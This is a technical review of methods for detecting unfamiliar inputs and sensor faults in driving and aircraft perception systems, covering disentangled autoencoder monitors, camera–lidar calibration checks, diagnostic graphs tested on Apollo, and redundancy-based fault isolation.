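### From latent variables to factor monitors

Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems*, build a monitor for each factor in four steps:

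1. **Partition.** They group training images so that mainly one factor varies within each group. Their rain group has drives with rain at 5%, 40% and 50% of the simulator's scale, and their brightness group has drives at 9%, 25% and 40%.
2. **Tune.** They train autoencoders with different values of *β* and different numbers of latent variables, and keep the one with the highest disentanglement score.
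3. **Map.** They measure how strongly each latent variable responds within each group. The most responsive one in the rain group becomes the rain monitor, and likewise for brightness. An overall detector uses the five most responsive variables from both groups.
4. **Monitor.** For each new image, they calculate the divergence of the monitored variables and rank it against 2,000 stored images. A martingale combines the ranks of the last 20 images, and an alarm follows when it stays high for long enough.

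The 1% limit on false alarms doesn't apply here, because consecutive images depend on each other and the team chose the thresholds through trial runs. The divergence depends on *μ*², so it is the same for *μ* = 2 and *μ* = −2. A rain monitor could therefore detect unusual rain without showing whether it was unusually heavy or light.

### Rain, brightness and a new road

The team tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a car that steers by camera. When rain was set to 60%, which is beyond the training range, the steering network crashed the car into a side wall. The table shows which monitors raised an alarm in example drives.

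| Test drive | Change | Overall detector | Rain monitor | Brightness monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| Heavy rain | Rain from 40% to 60% | Alarm | Alarm | No alarm |
| High brightness | Brightness from 25% to 60% | Alarm | No alarm | Alarm |
| Both | Rain from 50% to 75%, brightness from 40% to 60% | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| New road | Unfamiliar road and buildings | Alarm | No alarm | No alarm |

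The alarms came after about 12 images on average, or roughly one second. This is much faster than recency prediction, which needs at least 13 separate runs.

On the new road, the correct conclusion was that something other than rain or brightness had changed. Ramakrishna and colleagues report a "precision" of 46% for this conclusion over 20 repetitions. Their formula divides correct results by correct results plus misses, which is normally called recall, so the method was right for fewer than half of the new-road images. The overall detector scored 97% on a combined measure of misses and false alarms in tests that included this road, so most of the errors probably came from the factor monitors wrongly indicating a change in rain or brightness. A comparison method with a separate network for each factor scored about 1%.

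### How well the encoding separated the factors

The disentanglement score, the mutual information gap, measures how much more information the most informative latent variable carries about a factor than the second most informative one does. The score divides this difference by the total uncertainty about the factor and averages the result over the factors. A score of 1 means that, for each factor, one variable carries all the information and the others carry none. The best autoencoder scored 0.0018, so the most informative variable for each factor was barely more informative than the second.

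The gap considers one factor at a time, so it doesn't directly test whether a variable also responds to another factor. The sensitivities from the mapping step are more useful for this:

| Latent variable | Sensitivity to rain | Sensitivity to brightness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (rain monitor) | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 25 (brightness monitor) | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The rain monitor was almost as sensitive to brightness as to rain. It stayed below its threshold in the high-brightness drive, but a larger change in brightness might have set it off. So when both monitors alarm, an engineer can't be sure that both factors have changed. Ramakrishna and colleagues accept this ambiguity for correlated factors. If a latent variable shared by both factors reacted, they would attribute the shift to both.

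### Why real images were harder

The team also ran a preliminary test on nuImages, a collection of real driving photographs. The factors were the amounts of traffic and pedestrians, and every training drive had some of both. In a test sequence of 70 images that never showed both together, the overall detector flagged 65 and the pedestrian monitor flagged all but the first nine.

The traffic monitor's output stayed low, so it raised no alarm. The lack of an alarm could be correct or a miss. Ramakrishna and colleagues attribute the low output to traffic being mostly absent, but the monitor was supposed to raise an alarm when traffic was absent. Elsewhere, they describe the traffic in most of these images as within the training range, in which case no alarm would be correct. The disentanglement score was 0.0006, even lower than in the simulator.

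Ramakrishna and colleagues give several reasons why real data are harder. The image sequences have gaps in time, and the labels cover foreground objects such as cars but not the values of factors such as glare. Trees, shadows and reflections add detail that also affects the latent variables. Similar scenes in which only one factor changes, or changes gradually, are also hard to find. This last problem might be easier for an airline, whose aircraft return to the same runways in different weather.

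### Why unlabelled images can't separate the factors

The low scores are less surprising given a theorem in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018). The theorem states that no method can be guaranteed to learn a disentangled encoding from unlabelled images without further assumptions about the model and the data.

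A simple case shows why. Suppose that rain *r* and brightness *b* vary independently, each following a standard bell curve. Now define two mixtures:

*u* = (*r* + *b*)/√2 and *v* = (*r* − *b*)/√2

The mixtures *u* and *v* are also independent and follow standard bell curves. Anyone who knows *u* and *v* can calculate *r* and *b*, so a decoder that receives the mixtures can produce the same images with the same probabilities. Unlabelled images therefore give no reason to prefer an encoding that outputs *r* and *b* over one that outputs *u* and *v*. If the encoding outputs *u* and *v*, an increase of 1 in rain raises both by about 0.71, while an increase of 1 in brightness raises *u* and lowers *v* by the same amount. The theorem extends this argument to any two or more independent, continuous factors.

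Despite the theorem, assumptions about the network or the data can favour the right encoding. To test how well such assumptions work, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six methods, including the *β* version, on seven datasets. The random starting values and settings such as *β* seemed to matter more than the choice of method. They also found no reliable way to select the good models without knowing the true factors.

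Ramakrishna and colleagues use the true factors to select a model but not to train it, so their search can only choose among the encodings that training produces. But a low score on one measure isn't conclusive, because *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) reports that an encoding can count as disentangled by one measure and not by another.

### Training with groups that differ in one factor

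*Out of Distribution Reasoning by Weakly-Supervised Disentangled Logic Variational Autoencoder* (Rahiminasab, Yuhas and Easwaran, 2022) uses the groups during training as well. The method reserves latent variable 3 for rain and latent variable 6 for the type of city before training. The supervision is weak because it requires only groups of images that differ in a single factor, not an exact rain value for each image.

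Two rules then shape the encoding. The adaptation rule penalises the network if variable 3 has the same distribution for two groups that differ in rain. The isolation rule penalises it if any of the other 29 variables changes between those groups. The same rules apply to variable 6 and the city. They exclude the mixtures *u* and *v*, which unlabelled images allow, because a change in rain alone would move both variables and break the isolation rule. The method treats the rules as matters of degree because the network can rarely satisfy them completely.

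The training data were 3,000 CARLA images from two places, one with rural roads and one with highways, in low and moderate rain. The tests added heavy rain, no rain and an urban area. Rahiminasab and colleagues measured success by AUROC, here the probability that the monitor rates an image with an unfamiliar value of the factor as more unusual than one with a familiar value. They also ran Ramakrishna and colleagues' method on the same task.

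| Method | Variable for rain | Variable for city | AUROC, rain | AUROC, city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahiminasab and colleagues | 3 | 6 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Ramakrishna and colleagues | 125 | 125 | 0.70 | 0.25 |

The earlier method selected the same latent variable for both factors, so it couldn't have told them apart. An AUROC of 0.25 is also worse than guessing, because it means the unfamiliar city usually looked more normal than the familiar ones.

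The new encoding separated the factors much better. Variable 6 carried 0.69 units of information about the city, and the next most informative variable carried 0.02. For rain, the top two variables carried 0.36 and 0.01. If the units are based on natural logarithms, the uncertainty about a factor with two equally common values is also 0.69, and the mutual information gap is about 0.74. The same calculation gives about 0.007 for the earlier method.

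The rain result is in some doubt because of the paper's image counts. The paper describes equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images, but the counts match this only if images of familiar rain in the new city are treated as unfamiliar. In that case, a monitor that responded only to rain could score at most about 0.88, so a score of 0.98 would mean that it also responded to the city. A mistake in the paper's description seems more likely.

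Rahiminasab, Yuhas and Easwaran (2025), in *Disentangled and Distilled Encoder for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning with Rademacher Guarantees*, trained a compact encoder to imitate the original one while keeping the factors separate. With half of the neurons removed, it needed 54 milliseconds per image on a small onboard computer instead of 132, and 4.4 megabytes instead of 12.4. But AUROC fell from 97% to about 86% for rain and from 88% to about 80% for the background. The method still covered only two factors in CARLA.

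### What "unknown factor" means

If the overall detector raises an alarm and no factor monitor does, the result is "unknown factor". That result rules out the listed factors only if their monitors are reliable. It also doesn't distinguish among unlisted causes, so fog, a dirty lens or a new airport could each produce it.

Suppose that unusual rain or brightness causes 80 of every 100 alarms and something else causes the other 20. Suppose also that both factor monitors detect nothing unusual in 5% of the first group and, as on the new road, in 46% of the second. The system would then report "unknown factor" about 13 times, and about 9 of these reports would be right. It would wrongly attribute the remaining 11 alarms in the second group to rain or brightness.

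The second kind of error may be more harmful, because naming the wrong factor could lead an engineer to make the wrong repair. The isolation rule reduces this risk only for factors in the training groups. Nothing in training prevents dirt on the lens from affecting the rain variable, and Rahiminasab and colleagues didn't test a third factor. A harder test could use conditions that differ from the training data in exactly one, two or three of several factors, as Mallak and Maalouf did for driving networks.

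An unlisted change could also go undetected if it barely affects the monitored variables. *TC-VAE* (Meo, Goyal and Dauwels, 2023) reports an autoencoder that can uncover factors the training data don't explicitly show. This might help detect such changes, but someone would still have to work out what a new latent variable represents.

### Could camera angle be a factor?

In principle, engineers could reserve a latent variable for camera angle. They could mount a second camera beside the first, turn it by a known amount, and record with both. The two sets of images would have the same light, weather and aircraft position, and differ almost only in camera angle.

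The amount of data needed could become a problem as the number of factors grows. Rahiminasab and colleagues used 750 images for each combination of values. With two values per factor, three factors would require 6,000 images (8 combinations), and ten would require 768,000 (1,024 combinations). A designer could leave out some combinations, but the encoding might then separate the factors less well.

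A sideways turn of the camera poses a more basic problem, because it looks almost the same as a turn of the whole aircraft unless the nose is in view. Similar images receive similar encodings, so the "camera" variable would also respond to the aircraft's heading. The adaptation rule requires the variable to change when the camera turns, and the isolation rule requires it to stay the same when the aircraft turns, but no encoder can satisfy both if the two turns produce identical images.

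The variable could still be useful over many runs. If the aircraft points along the runway on average, a lasting change in the variable's average suggests that the camera has turned. The monitor would then rely on that assumption about heading as well as on the encoding.

A camera that tilts around its viewing direction is an easier case. The tilt makes the horizon slope in the image, and an aircraft on a level runway hardly leans to either side, so a latent variable for this tilt could indicate a camera problem fairly directly, provided that preprocessing doesn't crop out the horizon.

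### Explaining a detector's score with concepts

Another approach keeps the detector unchanged and looks for concepts that explain its score. *Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors* (Choi, Raghuram and colleagues, 2022) defines a concept as a direction in the features that a layer of an image classifier computes. Each image gets a score for each concept, and a person can name a concept by looking at images that score highly on it.

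To test whether the concepts explain the detector, the team rebuilds the layer's features from the concept scores alone and runs the detector on the result. "Detection completeness" is the share of the detector's advantage over guessing that remains. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.50, so if the detector's AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.88, the completeness is 0.38/0.40, or 95%. A second measure, concept separability, is how clearly the concept scores differ between accepted and rejected images.

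Choi and colleagues explained five detectors that worked with a classifier of 50 kinds of animal. For one detector, concepts chosen only to explain the classifier had a completeness of 0.77, while concepts chosen to take the detector into account reached 0.96. Learning the detector-specific concepts requires an additional set of unfamiliar images.

In one example, the detector took a photograph from a collection of places and wrongly accepted it as a collie. The concept "furry dog skin" had a high score, and the mistake was understandable because the photograph did contain such fur. The concept helps explain why the detector gave its score, but it does not identify what changed in the world.

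*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) builds the detector from the concepts themselves. A sparse autoencoder represents a layer's output as a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any image. The team trains one for each of several layers and compares an image's active features with the average for its predicted class. Across datasets with unfamiliar subjects, this raised the average AUROC from 89.4% to 92.4% for one type of network, but only from 89.3% to 89.6% for another.

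Early layers look more promising for identifying what changed. When the team plotted artificially corrupted photographs by their features, different types of corruption formed separate clusters in early layers but largely overlapped with ordinary images in the last one. This suggests that detectors using only the last layer discard evidence about the type of change. It also makes Hindy and colleagues' choice of a late layer for their brightness monitor look more questionable. An engineer would still need examples of each corruption to label the clusters.

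A vision-language model names each feature by describing the 25 training images that activate it most, so a feature can't be named "crooked camera" if every training image came from a straight camera. Karmacharya and colleagues found that unfamiliar images tend to activate features whose names fit those images less well, which makes the names least reliable for the images that need explaining.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check the names given to features. The team creates pairs of images that differ in exactly one attribute, such as a bird with a plain or striped belly, and tests whether the features matched to that attribute respond in the right direction. One concept can be split among several features, and concepts that often occur together can merge into one feature. Matching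 a longer list of features to an attribute improved statistical agreement with people's labels, but the features could respond less reliably when the attribute changed, so the team recommends lists of moderate length. The same test would suit an aircraft's monitor, using pairs of images that differ only in rain or camera tilt.

Some networks perform the task itself by predicting named concepts and then calculating their output from them, so an expert can correct a wrong concept. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, found that such corrections don't improve accuracy as they should on unfamiliar inputs, because the networks also use information that bypasses the named concepts. Their design uses this extra information only when it resembles the training data, which made corrections more effective.

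*Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) shows the most similar training images, some from the predicted class and some from other classes, instead of naming the factor that changed. This adds little computation, because the detector has already calculated the distances. For an aircraft with a tilted camera, the closest training image might show the same stretch of runway with a level horizon, and a person could recognise the difference at once.

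## Can cross-checks between sensors show that the camera is at fault?

Nightfall and a knock to the camera can both make images unfamiliar, but only the knock changes how the images line up geometrically with data from the vehicle's other sensors. A test of that alignment can therefore check specifically for miscalibration, with little effect from lighting. Calibration covers the intrinsic parameters, which describe lens properties such as focal length and distortion, and the extrinsic parameters, which describe the camera's position and orientation. A knock usually changes only the extrinsic parameters.

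### Reprojection error and the lens

Engineers usually measure miscalibration by the reprojection error. They take points with known positions in space, calculate from the stored calibration where each should appear in the image, and measure how many pixels away it actually appears. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, turning the camera by half a degree moves points near the image centre by about 9 pixels, however far away they are. Shifting the camera sideways by 10 centimetres moves a point 10 metres away by 10 pixels, but a point 100 metres away by only 1. Comparing the errors for near and far points can therefore show whether the camera has turned or shifted.

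A vehicle in service seldom has points with known positions. Cramariuc, Petrov and colleagues (*Learning Camera Miscalibration Detection*, 2020) instead trained a neural network to estimate miscalibration from a single image. They corrected the lens distortion in street photographs from a calibrated camera using deliberately wrong parameters, such as a focal length up to 20% too long. The network learned to estimate how far the wrong parameters had moved pixels on average, as a percentage of the image's diagonal. It apparently relies on regular shapes such as walls and street lamps, which look subtly wrong after a bad correction.

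A network trained on daytime images from Boston was about as accurate in Singapore. But Cramariuc and colleagues don't report the smallest error the network can detect. Its estimates are also biased when the true error is close to zero, because few training images had such small errors.

The reference calibrations were also uncertain. For one camera in KITTI, a standard driving dataset, the official calibrations for the four test days differed from the training day's by 0.78% to 2.37% of the image diagonal. In an image with a diagonal of 1,500 pixels, that would be 12 to 36 pixels. Nobody knows whether the camera had changed or the calibrations were imperfect. A detector can't reliably find errors smaller than those in its reference calibration.

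This method checks only the intrinsic parameters. It can't detect a camera that has turned on its mount, because the turn leaves the lens unchanged.

### Matching image edges to lidar points

To detect that the camera has turned, a monitor needs to compare its images with something outside the camera, such as measurements from the lidar that many cars carry. The image usually has an edge where the distance measured by the lidar jumps, as at the side of a parked van. Levinson and Thrun (2013), in *Automatic Online Calibration of Cameras and Lasers*, use the stored calibration to project these jumps onto the image and score how well they line up with image edges. They then compare this score with the scores for slightly different calibrations. If the stored calibration is right, every small adjustment should lower the score, but if the camera has turned, some adjustments raise it.

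In tests on thousands of frames, the monitor detected every miscalibration within one second of the error exceeding 0.25 degrees or 10 centimetres. Comparing the scores for small adjustments should also help to distinguish a turned camera from nightfall. Darkness weakens the image edges, which lowers the score for every adjustment, but it doesn't move the best match to a different angle. If the edges vanish, the test is inconclusive.

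Newer methods learn which features to compare between sensors. In *Cal or No Cal?*, Tahiraj, Swadiryus and colleagues (2025) trained two networks, one on images and one on projected lidar points, to produce similar features at each pixel when the sensors are aligned and different features when they aren't. A classifier then labels the pair as calibrated or miscalibrated. They trained it to accept errors of up to 0.3 degrees or 2 centimetres. For rotation errors of 0.5 to 1 degree, its accuracy was 99.00%, and it missed about 2% of the errors and raised no false alarms. For position errors of 4 to 10 centimetres, its accuracy was 99.22%.

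The false-alarm result is less reassuring than it looks, because the aligned sensors in the test had errors of at most 0.1 degrees, well inside the tolerance, and the test sequence had only 4,541 frames. Even with no false alarms in those frames, the true rate could be as high as 1 in 1,500, or one every two and a half minutes for a monitor that checks ten frames a second. Requiring several failed checks in a row would lower the rate if the errors in neighbouring frames are not too closely related.

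A camera–lidar check can also fail when neither sensor has moved. Tahiraj and colleagues found that their classifier detected 88% of lens errors of 3% to 5%, although they had trained it only on errors in position and angle. *Online Camera-LiDAR Calibration Monitoring and Rotational Drift Tracking* describes a motorway sequence in which lidar points missed a bollard in the image. Correcting a time delay of 5 milliseconds fixed the mismatch. A car at 130 kilometres per hour travels 18 centimetres in that time, but an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second travels only 2.5 centimetres, so the same delay would matter much less for the aircraft.

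The check may also not suit the equipment or the place. A student thesis, *Multi-LiDAR/camera calibration for automotive applications*, reports that two existing monitors failed with a lidar that doesn't rotate, because their method of finding corners didn't work on its data. A runway could cause similar trouble, because it is flat and gives the lidar few jumps in distance, while its painted markings create many image edges with no matching jump. The monitor would have to rely on signs, buildings and other aircraft.

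### Comparing how the sensors move

In *Automatic Miscalibration Detection and Correction of LiDAR and Camera Using Motion Cues*, Peng, Pi and colleagues (2024) estimate from the images how the camera has rotated since each of the previous seven frames, make the same estimate from the lidar, and compare the two. This avoids matching edges to distances. With the best settings, the method was 99.63% accurate, but they measured this on the same data they used to choose those settings.

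Comparing rotations works best at the moment of the knock. If something turns the camera by 2 degrees, the images show a rotation that the lidar doesn't register. Once every frame in the comparison comes from after the knock, the rotations match again, because a camera that points 2 degrees too far sideways still turns 30 degrees to the left when the vehicle does. If a ground vehicle bumped the camera while the aircraft was parked and switched off, this comparison wouldn't detect it.

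The direction of travel can still help show that the knock turned the camera. As a camera moves straight ahead, the scene appears to expand from a single point in the image, and turning the camera sideways moves that point. An inertial sensor can show when the aircraft isn't turning and, while it is speeding up, which way it accelerates. *OpenCalib (2022)*, a set of calibration tools for autonomous vehicles, includes one that compares the rotation and displacement between frames with inertial measurements during a drive. It also estimates the delay between the two sensors, so that a timing fault isn't mistaken for a turned camera.

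Two cameras can check each other in a similar way. A point in the left image could lie at any distance along a line of sight, which appears in the right image as a line called an epipolar line. The matching point must lie on that line. *Correcting Decalibration of Stereo Cameras in Self-Driving Vehicles (2020)* uses the number of matches that software finds by searching along these lines. This number falls as the cameras become more misaligned, but fog and darkness would lower it too, so a low count is weak evidence of misalignment. *TESO (2026)* instead measures how far matched points lie from their epipolar lines, and uses this to track the changing angle between the cameras. It needs no training data, and it followed the drift well on recordings from trucks in varied weather. It also found inconsistencies in KITTI's stereo calibrations.

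*CalQNet* (Zhong, Ye and colleagues, 2021) predicts from one pair of images whether the calibration has become bad enough for a motion-tracking system to fail. The prediction is useful for deciding whether to stop the vehicle, but it gives no more information about which camera moved.

### Which of the two sensors has moved?

If a lidar turns 3 degrees one way, its disagreement with the camera is the same as if the camera had turned 3 degrees the other way. Tahiraj, Wittal and Lienkamp (2026) point out in *FlowCalib* that calibration software usually adjusts the lidar data to fit the camera. If the camera is the sensor that moved, this makes the lidar data wrong as well.

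One method compares lidar data with the vehicle's movement. When a car drives straight ahead, fixed objects should move through the lidar's view parallel to the car's direction. If the lidar has rotated out of position, those objects also seem to drift sideways. The software estimates how each lidar point moves between scans, and a neural network classifies the pattern as aligned or misaligned.

In tests with artificial rotations, the network detected 79.72% of errors between 0.5 and 1 degree and 90.27% of those between 2 and 5 degrees. It also raised a false alarm for 187 of 714 aligned samples, or 26%. It detected just 24.73% of errors in which the lidar only tilted up or down. The researchers removed moving objects using the dataset's labels, which a car on the road wouldn't have.

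A test with this error rate can still be useful when combined with a camera–lidar check. Suppose the two sensors disagree by 0.5 to 1 degree and exactly one has moved, with each equally likely to be the one. If the lidar test finds no fault, the probability that the camera moved is 0.738 / (0.738 + 0.203), or about 78%. If it finds a fault, the probability that the lidar moved is about 75%. A better estimate would require repeated tests whose errors are reasonably independent.

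The table compares the smallest errors that the tests detected.

| Method | What it compares | Smallest error | Result at that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramariuc and colleagues | One image with the expected lens geometry | Not stated | Estimates biased near zero |
| Levinson and Thrun | Image edges with lidar distances | 0.25° or 10 cm | All detected within one second |
| *Cal or No Cal?* | Learned image and lidar features | 0.5° or 4 cm | 99.00% accuracy for turns, 99.22% for shifts |
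| *FlowCalib* | Lidar with vehicle movement | 0.5° | 79.72% detected, with 26% false alarms |

Precision of half a degree would be enough for the taxiing aircraft. Under TaxiNet's steering rule, a camera turned by 0.5 degrees moves the aircraft about 0.3 metres off the centreline, and a turn of about 2.5 degrees moves it 1.5 metres, which is Boeing's limit. If the camera's mount loosened slowly, one of these tests would therefore detect it long before the aircraft exceeded that limit, provided that the test works as well on a runway as on a street.

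### Dirty and blocked lenses

A patch of mud on the lens stays at the same pixels while the scene moves behind it. A monitor can therefore check for regions that remain blurred or unchanged while the vehicle moves. It has to exclude regions that normally stay the same, such as clear sky or the aircraft's own nose. Water drops are harder to detect because they run across the lens and bend light from the scene instead of simply blocking it.

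An even film of dirt lowers the contrast of the whole image, much as haze does, and leaves no outline to detect. A second camera facing the same way can help tell the two apart, because haze affects both cameras and dirt often affects only one. Cleaning the lens is a more direct test. If the contrast returns at once, dirt was probably the cause.

### How three sensors single out the camera

The tests so far each look for a particular fault. Antonante and colleagues provide a way to combine many tests, called a diagnostic graph. It has four ingredients:

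- A **failure mode** is one way in which a component or its output can be wrong, such as "the camera detector has missed an obstacle". It is either active or inactive.
- A **test** compares outputs or checks a single one, and it returns "pass" or "fail".
- The **scope** of a test is the set of failure modes that it checks.
- A **syndrome** is the full list of test results at one moment.

The graph links each test to the failure modes in its scope. The simplest algorithm looks for the smallest set of active failure modes that explains the syndrome.

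Suppose a car has a camera, a lidar and a radar, each with its own obstacle detector. A deer stands on the road, and the lidar and radar detectors find it but the camera detector doesn't. The camera–lidar and camera–radar comparisons fail, while the lidar–radar comparison passes. A single fault in the camera detector explains both failures, whereas a fault in the lidar alone wouldn't explain the camera–radar failure.

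With only the camera and the lidar, a failed comparison would have two equally simple explanations, a camera fault or a lidar fault. A designer could break the tie by assuming that the camera is less reliable, but the software would then attribute every disagreement to the camera, including those that the lidar caused.

Even with three sensors, the conclusion depends on what a passed test means:

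| If lidar and radar agree, then | Faults that fit the syndrome |
|---|---|
| Both are right | Camera |
| Both are right, or both are wrong | Camera; lidar and radar; all three |
| Nothing follows | Camera; camera and lidar; camera and radar; lidar and radar; all three |

In every row, the explanation with the fewest faults is that only the camera is wrong. Choosing that explanation is sensible if faults are rare and independent. For example, if each detector is wrong 1% of the time, a fault in the camera alone is 99 times as probable as faults in both the lidar and the radar but not the camera. But if a shared cause makes the lidar and radar fail together 1% of the time, the two explanations are about equally probable.

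### How many faults can a graph identify?

The diagnosability of a graph is the largest number of simultaneous faults that it is certain to identify correctly. The three-sensor graph has a diagnosability of 1 if the tests behave as in the first or second row. It can't identify two faults, because any two faulty detectors could make all three comparisons fail. If the tests behave as in the third row, the diagnosability is 0, because a faulty camera could pass every comparison and produce the same syndrome as no fault.

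The idea comes from research in the 1960s on computers whose processors test one another. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) applies that theory to vehicles. Identifying up to *t* faulty units requires at least 2*t* + 1 units, which means three for one fault and five for two. With only four units, two faulty ones could agree with each other and disagree with the two good ones, and nothing would show which pair was right. Each unit must also be tested by at least *t* others. Five processors in a ring, each testing only the next one, can therefore identify one fault but not two.

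The same paper suggests what the units could be on a vehicle. Images, lidar scans and inertial measurements can each give an estimate of how far the vehicle has moved and turned, so software can compare the three estimates even though the raw data have nothing in common.

Real tests also raise false alarms, so Antonante and colleagues describe a probabilistic version in which each failure mode has some probability of making a test fail. Suppose an active failure mode makes a test fail 90% of the time, an inactive one does so 2% of the time, and each detector is wrong 5% of the time. The camera–lidar comparison then passes with probability 0.98 × 0.98, or 96%, if both detectors are right, and 0.1 × 0.98, or about 10%, if only the camera detector is wrong.

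Given the deer syndrome, there is about a 94% probability that only the camera detector is wrong, and about a 3% probability that nothing is wrong and both failed comparisons are false alarms. If only the camera–lidar comparison had failed, a false alarm would be the most probable explanation, at about 80%, so the software can ignore an isolated failure that other tests contradict.

Under this model, two faults are easier to detect than one. If both detectors are wrong, the model gives the comparison a 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, probability of passing. But if both miss the same deer, their outputs agree and the comparison always passes. The model's probabilities are therefore least accurate for the faults that matter most, unless the designers add a relation that links the two failures directly.

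### Results on Apollo's driving software

Antonante and colleagues tested diagnostic graphs on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. They monitored four modules: the camera, lidar, and radar detectors, and a fusion module that merges the obstacles they detect. Each module's output had three possible failure modes (a missed or invented obstacle, a wrong position, or a wrong class), and each module had one of its own, for 16 in total.

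The team compared each of the six pairs of outputs for all three kinds of error, which gave 18 simple tests. The first test counts the obstacles in the area that both sensors cover and fails if the counts differ, so it would pass if the camera missed a deer but detected a pedestrian who wasn't there. The position test fails if two matching obstacles are at least 2.5 metres apart. A camera turned by 2 degrees moves an obstacle sideways by that much only at a distance of about 72 metres, so a dedicated calibration test would be far more sensitive.

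The team simulated difficult scenes, such as an overturned truck or a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle, at different times of day and in rain and fog. The simulator supplied the true obstacles. The team collected 1,650 snapshots and used 165 for testing.

The team scored fault detection separately from fault identification (deciding which failure modes are active). The table gives the accuracy of five methods on single snapshots. The factor graph is the probabilistic version described above, with probabilities learned from the training data. GraphSAGE is a neural network that works on graphs.

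| Method | Detection | Identification, all | Identification, outputs | Identification, modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor graph | 76.67% | 93.30% | 96.72% | 83.03% |
| GraphSAGE | 76.67% | 92.84% | 96.46% | 81.97% |
| Smallest set of faults | 89.09% | 91.06% | 93.69% | 83.18% |
| Fixed ranking of reliability | 89.09% | 92.39% | 94.65% | 85.61% |
| Every failure mode in a failed test's scope | 89.09% | 84.85% | 89.09% | 72.12% |

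The factor graph was the best at identification and among the worst at detection. The lower three methods report a fault as soon as any test fails, while the factor graph sometimes treats a failed test as a false alarm. An engineer could use a simple rule to detect a fault and the factor graph to identify it.

The identification scores are averages over individual failure modes. An accuracy of 93.30% over 16 failure modes means about one wrong label per snapshot on average, so the share of snapshots diagnosed completely correctly may be much lower than 93.30%.

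Most failure modes were also inactive most of the time, which makes a high accuracy easy to achieve. The factor graph found 67.12% of the active output failures, and 85.22% of the failures it reported were real. It follows from these percentages and the accuracy of 96.72% that 146 of the 1,980 output labels in the test set were active failures. A monitor that never reported a fault would therefore have an accuracy of 92.6% on outputs, which is better than the last method in the table. The factor graph got 65 labels wrong, compared with 146 for such a monitor, so the improvement is real but smaller than 96.72% suggests.

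The fixed ranking, which rates the radar most reliable and the camera least, identified faulty modules best. This may only be because the camera and lidar detectors were wrong more often than the radar in these scenes. A ranking chosen for one set of conditions could work badly in another.

Combining two successive snapshots allows extra tests, such as checking whether an obstacle has vanished between them. This raised the factor graph's identification accuracy from 93.30% to 93.60% and its detection accuracy from 76.67% to 81.60%.

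### What the guarantees are worth

If the tests were perfectly reliable, Apollo's graph would have a diagnosability of 5. If they could miss a problem when every failure mode in their scope is active, its diagnosability would be 3. If a passed test proves nothing, as the smallest-set method assumed in the experiment, it is 0. The graph usually still gave the right answer in that case, but it isn't guaranteed to.

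Diagnosability also depends only on the shape of the graph. The fusion module counts as a separate source of evidence, even though it computes its obstacles from the other three. An error in the camera's output can spread to the fusion output, so the two may agree.

Antonante and colleagues give a statistical guarantee as well. For *N* failure modes and *W* independent test snapshots, the expected number of wrong labels is, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, no more than

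average number in the test + *N* × √(ln(2/*δ*) / (2*W*))

With 16 failure modes, 165 snapshots and *δ* = 5%, the second term is about 1.7. The factor graph averaged about 1.1 wrong labels per snapshot, so the limit is about 2.8. Four times as many snapshots would halve the second term.

The formula requires independent snapshots that represent future driving. The team ran the tests every 0.3 seconds, so neighbouring snapshots show almost the same scene. The real uncertainty is therefore larger than the formula gives. The limit also doesn't apply to kinds of fault that were absent from the scenes.

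### When fog makes the working sensor look faulty

Fog can degrade several sensors at once. Its droplets scatter visible light, which lowers the contrast of camera images. They also scatter a lidar's pulses, so distant objects return less light and the fog itself can produce false points. Radar uses much longer wavelengths, so fog usually affects it far less.

Suppose fog prevents both the camera and the lidar from detecting a stopped car, while the radar still detects it. The camera and lidar agree with each other and disagree with the radar. The smallest explanation is a single fault in the radar, so the method would identify the only working sensor as the faulty one. The syndrome has the same form as in the deer example, where the sensor that disagreed with the others was wrong.

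Better probabilities can correct this. If the camera and lidar each fail independently on 1% of drives, both fail together on only 0.01% of drives. If fog makes both fail on 2% of drives, the joint failure is twice as probable as a radar fault that occurs on 1% of drives. Diagnostic graphs let designers include a shared cause like fog, but the designers have to think of it beforehand. A direct measurement of visibility would be stronger evidence, and many airports already have instruments that measure it along the runway.

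A shared failure can also let every test pass. Antonante and colleagues simulated a deer crossing the road, a scene that was not in the training data. At first the radar detected the deer and the camera didn't, so the monitor raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. The car needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. As the car approached, the deer left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's. Neither the lidar nor the camera detected it, so every test passed and the alarm stopped until the radar detected the deer again.

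In ten further runs at different times of day and in different weather, the first alarm came an average of 7.54 seconds before the collision, and there were no false alarms. An engineer could prevent the gap by keeping an alarm active for a few seconds, or by giving the software a rule that a deer can't suddenly disappear.

### Fault isolation in aircraft

Aircraft designers have long used redundancy to find faulty sensors, a task they call fault detection and isolation. "Isolation" means finding which component is faulty. Many airliners have three independent systems for measuring airspeed. If these give 140, 141 and 120 knots, software following a simple rule uses the middle value, 140, and disconnects the third system if the disagreement lasts. If the two remaining systems later disagree, the crew or the software can detect a fault but needs other evidence to decide which value is wrong.

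Satellite navigation receivers use the same principle with different measurements. A receiver has four unknowns, its three coordinates and its clock error, so signals from four satellites always fit some position. Signals from five satellites can contradict each other, so the receiver can detect that one is bad. It can't tell which one, because leaving out any of the five leaves four that fit. With six satellites, the receiver can leave out each signal in turn. If one is bad, the remaining five normally agree only when the receiver has left out the bad one.

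Designers can also check a sensor against a known physical relation instead of a spare sensor. For example, satellite positions that show no sideways drift would contradict the camera's heading estimate of 2 degrees.

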